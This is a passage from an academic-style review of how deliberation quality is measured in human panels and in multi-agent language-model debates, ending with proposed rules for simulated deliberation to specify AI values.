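Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 questions, so it doesn't explain the increase in single-peakedness. In one poll, organizers randomly assigned half of the groups to discuss tax sharing first and the other half a local airport. Rankings on tax sharing became more single-peaked mostly while people were discussing it, so the discussion itself probably caused the change.

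List and colleagues think that familiar issues showed no increase because public debate had already organized people's views. The table makes this explanation look more convincing than it is. Each familiar issue had three options, so if there are no ties, at least two thirds of people must fit some line by arithmetic alone. When List and colleagues rescaled their measure so that this minimum counted as 0 and a perfect fit as 1, the familiar issues started at about 0.27, which left plenty of room to improve. On these issues, the share of people who fit a line rose by 8 points among participants who did well on the final quiz and fell by 11 points among the rest. Knowledge may therefore matter more than familiarity, although people who do well on quizzes differ in other ways too.

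List and colleagues explain the effect mainly by "meta-agreement", in which people come to agree on what the choice is about without agreeing on what to choose. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, examine whether this idea holds up. One difficulty is that people can arrange options in the same order for different reasons. One person may order coal, gas and wind from cheap to clean, and another from old to new. People may also copy a ranking from a party they support, as List and colleagues acknowledge.

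A line that fits everyone's preferences can also leave out a relevant concern. Tara's original worry, that a limit would make gambling respectable, may have been a good one. If a facilitator kept describing the choice as "more or less restriction" until she dropped the worry, the discussion got worse even though the vote became easier.

### Do choices follow from reasons?

Rankings alone can't show whether people's choices fit their values and beliefs. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI. It works as follows:

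1. Each member privately rates about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, covering both facts and values, from most agree to most disagree.
2. Each member ranks a small number of policies.
3. For every pair of members, researchers calculate *r*, the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and *q*, the correlation between their rankings of the policies.
4. They average the gap between *r* and *q* over all pairs and rescale it:

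DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r − q|

A score of 1 means people agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the considerations behind them. For the gambling panel, suppose Sami and Tara both worry about addiction while Rosa cares most about freedom, and Tara's change of mind doesn't affect the correlations between their concerns.

| Pair | r | q before Tara's change | q after |
|---|---|---|---|
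| Rosa and Sami | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rosa and Tara | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sami and Tara | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average gap falls from 0.47 to 0.1, so the DRI rises from 0.07 to 0.8. Rosa and Tara now rank the policies in opposite orders, as one would expect from people who see the issue so differently.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe a jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed much more about the considerations than about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers. Deliberation raised the jury's score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) from −0.07 to 0.49. The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, by about 0.11 on average. It rose more in forums that began with activities to build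 trust, especially if members wrote their own ground rules. It did not rise more in longer forums.

Most of the obvious objections are that the score can rise without good reasoning. If Rosa copies the others' ratings as well as their rankings, the gaps shrink. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that conformity on both would increase the DRI, but they reply that members answered privately and that those who went on disagreeing also became more consistent. This is a good answer to the worry about social pressure, but a weaker one to the possibility that some people sincerely adopted the group's whole outlook.

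A group's DRI can also rise because dissenters leave. At one forum on climate change, the most committed skeptics left once they realized their views wouldn't prevail, and the remaining group's DRI improved. The higher score may fairly describe those who stayed, but organizers could easily mistake it for success.

The index can also penalize someone with a good reason. Suppose two members agree on 29 of 30 statements, but only one of them accepts the last, that the government has promised casino workers not to close their workplaces. Because of that belief, this member ranks the options in the opposite order from the other. Their disagreement makes sense, but the DRI gives all statements equal weight and so treats it as a severe inconsistency.

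*Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) reports a technical problem with an index Veri helped to develop. When two correlations are both near zero, the gap between them is small, so meaningless answers can look consistent. In his simulations, random answers scored 0.39 with 30 people and 0.68 with 100. His correction gives less weight to weak correlations and hardly changed the gains in five real forums.

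But those simulations correlated answers across people, not between pairs of people as Niemeyer and colleagues did. With the pairwise formula, people who rated 30 statements and ranked five policies at random would score only about 0.1, regardless of group size. The problem therefore doesn't undermine the Queensland result, but it matters for anyone who uses the across-people version on large groups or on answers from language models.

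### Procedure, stability and later endorsement

Many researchers judge the discussion itself. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists first used on parliamentary debates, scores how well speakers justify their claims and whether they appeal to more than their own interests. It also scores efforts to find common ground and respect for other groups, their demands and their counterarguments. Li and colleagues used a version of it, with an added score for engagement, to evaluate the groups that had talked to an AI. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, note that researchers haven't established what score counts as high or low, so the index is better for comparing discussions than for deciding whether a single discussion was good enough.

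Fair procedure is valuable even if it doesn't improve the verdict, but it doesn't ensure that everyone affected is heard. A panel of casino owners could divide speaking time equally and treat every counterargument with respect without ever hearing from a gambler's family. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that a polite discussion may fail to bring people's perspectives together, and that people can come to reason in the same way and still disagree about what to do.

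Organizers can check whether a verdict was an accident by asking the same people again after several months, or by repeating the discussion with different members, facilitators and speaking orders. Suppose that 60% of panels would choose a limit on losses and 40% would choose no restrictions. Two panels would then reach the same verdict with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, barely above the 50% expected if each panel chose at random. If 90% would choose a limit, the figure rises to 82%. A government that convened only one panel could not tell these two situations apart.

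But prejudices can be very stable, and a slanted briefing will push every panel the same way. Some instability is also healthy, since people who learn something important in the months after a verdict should reconsider. A change of verdict is therefore a reason to investigate, and is most worrying when nobody can justify it.

Organizers can also ask participants later whether they still endorse the verdict and the way they reached it. This standard appeals most to people who think value depends on endorsement. But the process that produced the verdict may also have produced the endorsement. Someone who joins a cult, for example, will usually say a year later that it was the best decision of their life. One safeguard is to describe the process to people beforehand and ask whether they would trust their own judgment after going through it. Most people would trust their judgment after reading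 balanced briefings and meeting gamblers' families, but far fewer would after spending a month in isolation with a charismatic leader. However, people may also reject an experience that would have taught them something.

### What discussion does to moral judgments

These standards are hard to apply to moral dilemmas. In a 2019 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates*, more than 3,000 people at live events rated how acceptable various controversial actions were, then met in groups of three to try to agree on a rating. Groups reached consensus more often when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and another member was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates also had the most influence on the group's rating.

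The finding is useful to anyone who wants groups to agree, but it doesn't show that the groups' judgments improved. Confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy even on factual questions, and a position isn't right just because it's in the middle of a moral scale. In a debate about slavery, a confident moderate could have helped the group agree on something terrible.

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami found a shift in a particular moral direction. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), they gave people dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, for example by sacrificing one person to save several. Participants judged the dilemmas alone, then together in groups of four or five, and then alone again. The groups found the rule-breaking more acceptable than their members did on average, both before and after the discussion.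 Their judgments were more utilitarian, in the sense that they put more weight on the total good an action does. (A later section covers a similar shift in groups of language models.)

Utilitarians might call this an improvement, while people who think it's wrong to sacrifice someone to benefit others would say the groups' judgment got worse. Neither side can appeal to a known answer, but they may still be able to agree on what caused the shift, and some causes would give less reason to trust the groups than others.

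### Better reasoning, less stress or less blame?

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami favored stress as the explanation for the shift toward utilitarian judgments in groups, since breaking a moral rule is upsetting and company may make it less so. In a second experiment, conducted online, people's anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. But if relief from stress caused the shift, the shift should last as long as the relief. In the first experiment, at least, people's judgments became less utilitarian again once they answered alone.

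People may also feel less responsible in groups. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* describes earlier findings that deciding together lets people distance themselves from regret and shift blame to others. They may be right to expect less blame. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, participants punished accidental harm less when people had caused it as a group, although they punished failed attempts to cause harm as severely in groups as alone. Shared responsibility would explain why the shift faded when people answered alone.

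The third explanation is that discussion makes people think harder about consequences. An ordinary dilemma can't test this, because someone who would kill one person to save five may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or be quick to act. Psychologists separate these motives with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. They vary whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. The pattern of answers shows how much each motive matters.

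*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that applied this model to human groups. The groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to moral rules and no quicker to act. That is evidence against stress relief as the main cause. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* reports that people become more sensitive to moral rules under stress, so relief from stress should have made the groups less sensitive to them.

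More direct experiments could separate the three explanations further:

| If the shift comes from | Then it should |
|---|---|
| Attention to consequences | Grow when members discuss the consequences in detail, and last when they later decide alone |
| Less stress | Also appear when people relax alone before deciding |
| Shared responsibility | Also appear when groups vote without talking, and shrink when one named member has to answer for the decision |

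There may be more than one cause. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues also mention an experiment in which creating a social connection between two people made them more likely to agree to sacrifice one person to save many. Feeling friendly towards a partner is not a reason to think a third person's death is acceptable.

If shared responsibility were the main cause, both utilitarians and their opponents would have reason to distrust the shift, because spreading the blame doesn't change what happens to the victim. Stress is harder to assess, because distress may cloud people's judgment but may also be how they notice that they're about to do something terrible. Even clear evidence that groups pay more attention to consequences wouldn't settle the moral dispute, since opponents of utilitarianism think people can give consequences too much weight.

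### Combining the standards

A panel can meet any one of these standards and still seem worse, but it does so in a different way for each standard, so a panel that meets several is harder to fault. Some requirements can reasonably come first. Members should know the main facts, including those that are awkward for their own side, and their conclusions should change if those facts change. The discussion should include people whom the decision affects, and members should record their views privately before and after it. A panel that fails any of these requirements has a defect that both realists and their opponents can recognize. A high score elsewhere shouldn't make up for that defect, as it could if organizers added all the scores into one total.

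Organizers should then repeat the discussion with different members and facilitators, and publish how much the verdicts vary. They should measure endorsement before the discussion, after it and months later, including among people who lost the vote or never took part. Agreement, single-peakedness and the DRI help describe what kind of disagreement remains, but none should be used to judge the verdict's quality.

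This combination of requirements can rule out bad discussions but still allow more than one verdict. Suppose that 20 panels on gambling meet all the requirements, and that 12 choose a limit on losses while eight choose no restrictions. A realist will think that at least eight panels were wrong, but can't tell from the count which ones. Someone who ties value to endorsement may have to accept that people would endorse either policy, depending on which conversation they happened to have. The government could adopt the limit because more panels chose it, which might be a fair way to decide. It would still have to settle who counts as affected, for instance whether to include children who may gamble as adults, and that is also a question of value.

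## Deliberation among language models

Repeating a citizens' panel 20 times would cost a government millions, but repeating one with language models costs very little. Researchers can also replay the models' discussion with one message deleted, or with the speakers unable to see one another. Language models are the only simulated deliberators so far, so experiments on them are the closest thing to a test of proposals like Leike's.

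In most of these experiments, several agents discuss a question. Each agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions. Computer scientists call the procedure multi-agent debate:

1. Each agent answers without seeing the other answers.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds, and the majority of the last answers becomes the group's answer.

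*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 81.5% of systems run debates between copies of a single model, so the agents are usually nearly identical.

### Does debate beat a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. It also proved a theorem about a simplified debate, which works like drawing balls from urns. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each agent draws a ball, announces it and puts it back. Every agent then adds a matching ball to its urn for each announcement, including its own. On average, three of the five announcements are right, so an urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%.

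The share of right balls is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall but its expected next value always equals its present value. A lucky first round would raise the share to 73% and an unlucky one would lower it to 40%, but over many debates the gains and losses average out. The majority vote gets slightly less accurate because the agents have now all heard the same answers. A majority of the first five announcements is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the next five.

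The proof assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent it hears from, which holds for identical copies that all see one another. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them, which rules out most of what discussion is supposed to do. An agent in this model that reads "7 times 13 is 91" adds one ball without checking the arithmetic. The theorem is therefore best understood as a baseline, showing that debate can raise average accuracy only if agents respond to right answers differently from wrong ones.

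In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate among small models usually did no better than a vote. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of test questions, with five agents and the best of three debate formats.

| | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

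Debate beat voting on some sets of questions, such as the medical ones for Qwen. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting both raised accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to about 94%, so debate added nothing to the vote. In another test, Choi and colleagues prevented any agent that got a question right from changing its answer. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows that ordinary debates often lose right answers that some agent had found.

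Other researchers have looked for conditions that make debate more effective. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more likely to be right and agents give them more weight. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that gains depend on whether some agent proposes the right answer at the start, much as "truth wins" in human groups usually requires a member who has solved the puzzle. But in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), voting did at least as well as debate when small models had the same computing budget for each method. In weak groups, voting among different models, without debate, raised accuracy 10 to 20 points above that of the best member.

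A stronger model that arbitrates between programs can be much more accurate than a vote. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026) tested three programs that read chemical structures from images. The best program was right 46.0% of the time, and a plurality vote was right 52.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, arbitrating between the programs' answers through a debate, was right 61.9% of the time, which is about how often at least one program had the right answer. The result is impressive, but the procedure resembles an expert questioning three witnesses more than a discussion among equals.

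### Agreement that adds no evidence

An agent may change its answer because it has had another chance to think, regardless of what the others wrote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by having three copies of a model either debate or answer for the same number of rounds, each seeing only its own earlier answers. The table shows changes after three rounds, in percentage points.

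| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with agents working alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The gain for Llama could be chance, but unanimous errors clearly rose for all three models.

Batra and colleagues also ran debates for twelve rounds. When agents initially disagreed on a question, 94% to 99% of debating groups ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents worked alone. The three debating agents were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes by the correlation formula from the jury theorems, while three agents working alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Agreement among three agents after a long debate is therefore little more informative than one agent's answer.

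The agents responded to each other's reasons. For Qwen, a message containing only another agent's reasoning had about twice the influence of one containing only the agent's answer. But accuracy barely improved, so the reasoning can't have spread right answers much better than wrong ones.

The agents' written reasons are a poor guide to why they changed their answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen just after it had read the other messages, before it had written any reasoning, and found that 65% of the answers it was going to change had already changed. The figure was 22% for agents working alone. A transcript can therefore look like careful reconsideration when the model is mostly justifying an answer it has already switched to.

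Groups of models also have trouble with hidden-profile tasks, where the best answer depends on facts that different members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports consistent failures on such tasks and provides 65 of them for further testing, including five adapted from experiments on people.

### Panels of judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of more capable models. The panels judged claims about unfamiliar technologies after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Instructions gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one. The true belief had a majority of one in some panels and the false belief in others. The judges then discussed each claim for three rounds.

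Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. With seven judges, discussion raised individual accuracy in diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but this could be due to chance. Requiring uniform panels of three to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

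The difference shows up in what happened to minorities:

| Panels of seven | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Diversity looks valuable here, but the judges in diverse panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of roles helped. Some of the judges' stubbornness may also come from their instructions, which were to answer from their assigned belief unless the debate gave them strong reasons to revise it.

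Carro and colleagues also tested people. Groups did best when they read the debate and then voted, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With an ordinary vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three models from different companies. When the final vote split two to one, the dissenter was right 25.5% of the time. The paper attributes this to errors that the models share because of similar training. That may be part of the explanation, but the figure alone is weak evidence for it. On yes-or-no questions, if three voters are independent and each is right 75% of the time, the dissenter will be right in 25% of splits even without shared errors.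 Shared errors are a better explanation on multiple-choice questions, where independent voters would less often pick the same wrong answer.

### Moral dilemmas

Keshmirian and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of models become more utilitarian, as groups of people do. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Copies of a model discussed dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds, then privately rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good.

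In moral dilemmas, all six models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five others, as more acceptable after discussion than when they answered alone. GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not shift significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

The similarity to people may be superficial. Human groups seem to shift because they pay more attention to consequences, while the models shifted in different ways. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best outcome. Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to some choices with the worst outcomes, which no utilitarian would recommend. The models working alone were not given six rounds of reflection to match the discussion, so some of the shift may come from writing more about the dilemma.

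In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model) discuss 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The models agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the dilemmas, but the average gap between their preferences and those of the millions of people who had answered similar questions online grew from 0.209 to 0.315 on the study's scale. Todorov and colleagues explain that discussion turned moderate preferences into simple rules such as "always save humans".

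Part of this effect comes from combining votes. If each of five models independently saved the humans 80% of the time, a majority vote would save them 94% of the time without any discussion. Todorov and colleagues compared the group decisions with all the first votes pooled, so they can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of combining five votes into one decision. The human answers also came from people who hadn't discussed the dilemmas, and discussion might have changed their answers too.

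### Simulated people who agree too much

A simulated panel may lack diversity before deliberation begins. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt had seven language models answer 100 philosophical questions in the role of 277 real philosophers. The real philosophers' answers had 1.8 to 3.6 times as much variance as the models' answers.

The models also relied on stereotypes. They predicted that specialists in ancient philosophy would be 69 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The real difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. A panel of these simulated philosophers would disagree too little, and some of its disagreements would reflect stereotypes.

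*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers an explanation. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model may correctly report this when asked, yet answer "yes" nearly every time it plays a member of the group, because it gives the most likely answer instead of answering "yes" with 60% probability. Loss of diversity isn't always this severe, though. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models predicting answers to a Mandarin-language survey preserved about 85% of the variance, while a standard statistical method preserved 72%.

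Stronger models still simulate public opinion poorly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen-3.8-flash. They simulated 640 Korean citizens with detailed biographies and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, support for a position among simulated citizens differed from support among real Koreans in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favored a position more than another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction only 49 times.

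Jang and colleagues then had groups of six of these citizens discuss a question for three rounds, with three starting on each side. The citizens replied to one another respectfully, and 35% to 50% of them changed sides. But when the researchers hid everyone else's messages from each citizen, the groups ended with nearly the same split on average in five of the six models. On most questions, GPT-6-sol groups also ended with about the same split whether everyone had started on one side or the other. The final split seems to depend mostly on the model. Adding a one-line reminder of their starting position made citizens change sides much less often.

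This seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that agents strongly influence one another. One possible explanation is that a model has a favorite side on many policy questions, and its characters drift towards that side whether or not they talk with other agents. It may have no favorite answer to a factual question it finds hard, so the other agents' messages matter more. The two studies also used different models, so this is only a guess. In any case, a change of mind is weak evidence of persuasion, because an agent may revise its answer when simply asked to reconsider, without seeing what any other agent wrote (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026).

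In the most direct test of Leike's idea, Jang and colleagues modelled 498 people surveyed for a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The simulation matched neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed. Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation is better for finding arguments than for predicting what the public would decide.

Leike proposed training models on recordings of real deliberations, which none of those simulations did. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *DEBATE*. They recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four, then built a simulated twin of each person. Without extra training, the twins converged much more than the people had. Training three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, even on new topics, but the models still didn't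 change their opinions as people did. These results give Leike's method some support, though the simulations were far from faithful.

### Which results would carry over

If someone could accurately simulate a thousand different people, the simulations' votes would probably become correlated as they talked, as real people's votes do. But people often recognize a good argument, so accurate simulations should do better than the urn model on questions with demonstrable answers. Copies of one person, which Christiano's proposal allows, would start in a worse position, like Carro and colleagues' uniform panels.

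The narrow range of opinions and the drift towards a model's favorite side are more likely to be artefacts of having one model play every participant. Using models from several companies may not prevent this. *Argument Collapse* (2026) finds that models from different companies repeat the same few arguments on public issues, while human writers use a wider range. The extent of this similarity is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamines a well-known claim that models converge on the same metaphors, and argues that the measurements behind it can't distinguish a real lack of ideas from a shared style or the effect of a narrow prompt.

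The utilitarian shift is harder to classify. It appears in people and in models from several companies, which suggests it isn't a quirk of one company's training. But all these models learned from human writing and may have picked up the pattern from it without sharing whatever causes it in people.

Better models could also make simulated panels less faithful. A model that reasons better than the citizen it is playing may notice a flaw the citizen would have missed, and change its mind when the citizen wouldn't have. This might improve the discussion, but it would make the simulation worse by Leike's standard of matching what a real mini-public would decide.

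## Rules for an idealized deliberation

Even perfectly accurate simulations of people would copy early speakers, defer to rank and keep quiet about their doubts, because people do. A specification for idealized deliberation therefore needs rules for how members talk. Each rule in the table addresses a distortion that researchers have found or predicted. "Experiments" means that experiments with people support the rule, and "models" means that only mathematical models support it. "Inferred" means that nobody has tested the rule by itself, but it follows from what is known about the distortion.

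| What goes wrong | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People copy whoever speaks first | Everyone records a private written judgment before the discussion | Experiments, mostly on protocols that combine it with other rules |
| Facts that only one member knows never come up | Members share facts and reasons before they say what they prefer | Experiments |
| Only the dissenters disclose their evidence | Members give the reasons they know on every side | Models |
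| Members defer to rank and reputation | Names and status stay hidden at first | Inferred |
| A few members do most of the talking | Each member has speaking time that nobody else can use | Experiments on who gets heard, inferred for the quality of the verdict |
| Like-minded groups become more extreme | Every group includes people who really disagree | Experiments |
| One group's accident decides the outcome | Several groups deliberate separately, and organizers compare the results | Experiments, on numerical questions |
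| People give in to the majority | The final judgment is private | Experiments, with mixed results |
| A group verdict hides objections | Members who disagree can put their reasons on record | Inferred |

Even the rules marked "experiments" have weaker support than the word suggests. On a question of value, the experiments give reason to think a rule will reduce a particular distortion, but not that the verdict will be right. The experiments also lasted only hours or days, while an idealized deliberation might last a simulated lifetime. Hiding members' names may work for an afternoon, but after a year they would recognize one another's style.

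### Where the rules conflict

Recording a judgment can make people cling to it. Simulated citizens changed sides less often when Jang and colleagues reminded them of their starting positions. The effect came from the citizens' own earlier statements. They changed sides more often again when the researchers removed those statements before asking for their positions, but not when the researchers removed an ally's statements.

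People can't forget what they wrote, but in a simulation, the organizers could copy each member, ask only the copy for a first judgment, and have the original join the discussion. The organizers would then have the independent judgments, and nobody in the discussion would have a position to defend.

Hiding members' status makes it harder for a group to use their expertise. Groups that discussed a murder case did better when everyone knew who had extra information about each suspect. A reasonable compromise is to hide everything about the members during the first exchange of reasons, then reveal experience that bears on a factual claim.

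Speaking order is harder to settle. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between two copies of a weaker language model and one stronger model, both with the stronger model speaking first and with it speaking last. They used ten combinations of models and 798 questions with known answers. Each model saw everything said before its turn, so only the opening answer was independent. When the stronger model spoke last, it had much less influence and the group was less accurate. Instructing it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy.

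This seems to contradict the cascade models, in which a group can do worse when its best-informed member speaks first. The results probably differ because everyone in the cascade models has an independent impression worth hearing, whereas the two weaker agents were copies of one model and had less to add. On questions of value, nobody can say in advance which member is stronger, so it makes sense to vary the speaking order.

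Order might matter less in longer discussions. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. All three leaned further right early on if the Republican opened, and further left if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. A specification can't rely on length to remove order effects, since order still affected the final answers in Xu and colleagues' debates after four rounds.

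Writing everything down first doesn't remove the problem either, because people still read the statements in some order. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which agents read viewpoints that others had written independently, and the viewpoints placed later had more influence. Each reader should therefore get the statements in a different order.

### Running the same people again

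A simulation can save every participant's state before a discussion and rerun it from there, changing one thing each time, such as who speaks first, to see whether the group decides differently. This can't be done with a real assembly, because its members remember the discussion they had.

| What changes | What a different result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much of the outcome is chance |
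| Another member speaks first | Dependence on speaking order |
| Each member reflects alone for the same time | The effect of other people |
| Members see one another's votes but no reasons | Conformity or deference |
| One argument is missing | How much the verdict depends on that argument |
| Different people take part | Dependence on who was chosen |

Some of these checks already exist for language models. Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same questions again without discussion, and 16% of the answers changed (5% to 30%, depending on the model). Without this check, researchers might have attributed those changes to debate.

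The citizens also ended with nearly the same average split when they reflected alone, but an average can stay the same even when members influence each other. When Jang and colleagues compared individual groups of six, they found that hearing the others changed a group's final split by about 0.3 people more than chance variation did. Organizers should therefore compare each member with a copy of that member who reflected alone, as well as comparing the totals.

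Reruns can't reveal blind spots that the same seven people bring to every run. The checks are also weaker if an AI predicts the deliberation instead of running it, as Christiano's proposal allows. The same AI would then predict the reruns, so a mistake in its model of people could affect every rerun in the same way.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a dying patient asks an AI whether their estranged son has called. He hasn't. May the AI say that he has? The options are never to lie, to lie only to patients who asked beforehand for comforting answers, and to lie whenever it would comfort the patient. Here is one way to combine the rules:

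1. A program draws 140 people at random and saves a copy of each. The copies answer privately. The program uses their answers to form 20 groups of seven, each with supporters of at least two options.
2. Everyone reads the same briefing, which supporters of all three options have checked for omissions.
3. Members write down the best reasons they know for each option, without naming a favorite. The program removes the names and shuffles the reasons separately for each reader.
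4. Each group talks for five rounds, in which every member has ten minutes that nobody else can use. After the first round, members learn about relevant experience, for example that one of them works in a hospice. Anyone with a new reason can ask for another round, up to a limit of 20 rounds.
5. Members privately rank the options. Those who disagree with their group's result can then write a dissent.
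6. The program restarts each group six times, so that every member opens the discussion once. It also runs the other comparisons in the table above.

Now suppose that after reflecting alone, 45 of the 140 people would allow the lie whenever it comforts, but only 12 would after discussion. When members see only one another's votes, 40 still support the option, so conformity explains little of the change. But when the program removes the argument that patients who know an AI tells comforting lies will stop believing its good news, 38 support the option. Most of the change therefore depends on that argument.

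That argument includes a factual claim that researchers can check with real patients. If patients trust the AI just as much, the groups should start again with a corrected briefing. If the claim is true, the organizers know that people changed their minds for a relevant reason, although they still can't prove that the reason deserved so much weight.

### When the groups disagree

Suppose that 11 of the 20 groups settle on lying only to patients who asked for comforting answers, and six settle on never lying, regardless of who speaks first. The other three switch between these two answers depending on who speaks first.

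When groups reach different verdicts, the organizers should first check whether the groups relied on different facts. If they did not, each group reads the strongest reasons and dissents from the groups that disagreed with it, and its members vote privately again. The organizers keep the separate verdicts on record.

If the split remains, counting groups won't resolve it. Excluding the three groups that switch, the more permissive rule leads 11 to six. It would lead by at least that much about one time in six even if each group were equally likely to choose either answer. Running 2,000 more groups could show which answer is more common, but if 65% of groups choose that answer, about a third would still reject it after careful discussion.

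All 20 groups, however, reject lying to patients who never asked for comforting answers, so the AI can adopt that rule. For patients who did ask, the specification needs a rule for what the AI does when groups disagree, and the designers should choose it before they see the results. The AI could follow the majority of groups. It could also refrain from lying, in line with Yudkowsky's suggestion that blocking something should take less agreement than making it happen. Or it could leave the matter to each hospital, which would let people change the answer later.

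Another option is a moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its support and the delegates bargain over many questions at once. Those who oppose all lying might give way on this question in return for strict honesty elsewhere. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. But a parliament also depends on its bargaining rules, and the example of the 1% who want to create a hell shows how badly such rules can go wrong.

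Persistent disagreement may also mean that no single answer exists. Lukas Gloor makes this point about individuals in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reasoning for people who doubt that morality is objective. If small changes to someone's process of reflection led them to adopt very different values with equal confidence, Gloor would call their values under-defined, and he sees nothing wrong with accepting this as long as the person knows it could happen. By the same reasoning, the output for the dying patient should state the shared rule, the remaining split, the reasons on each side and how the AI will act in the meantime, rather than give a single verdict.

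### Pressure inside the ideal environment

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has objected that in an ideal environment, social pressures could become harmful or people could become twisted in ways we can't yet predict. He argues that because we can recognize such failures from outside, we can't simply define human values as whatever the process produces.

One reply is that the simulated people can worry about the same failures. They could isolate part of their society, watch it from outside and fix what goes wrong. Armstrong answers that they might not think of a problem until after they have altered themselves. He adds that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on simulated people, and that we agree more with our present values than with whatever theirs become. He therefore wants us to solve problems about values early and leave the technical ones to our simulated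 successors.

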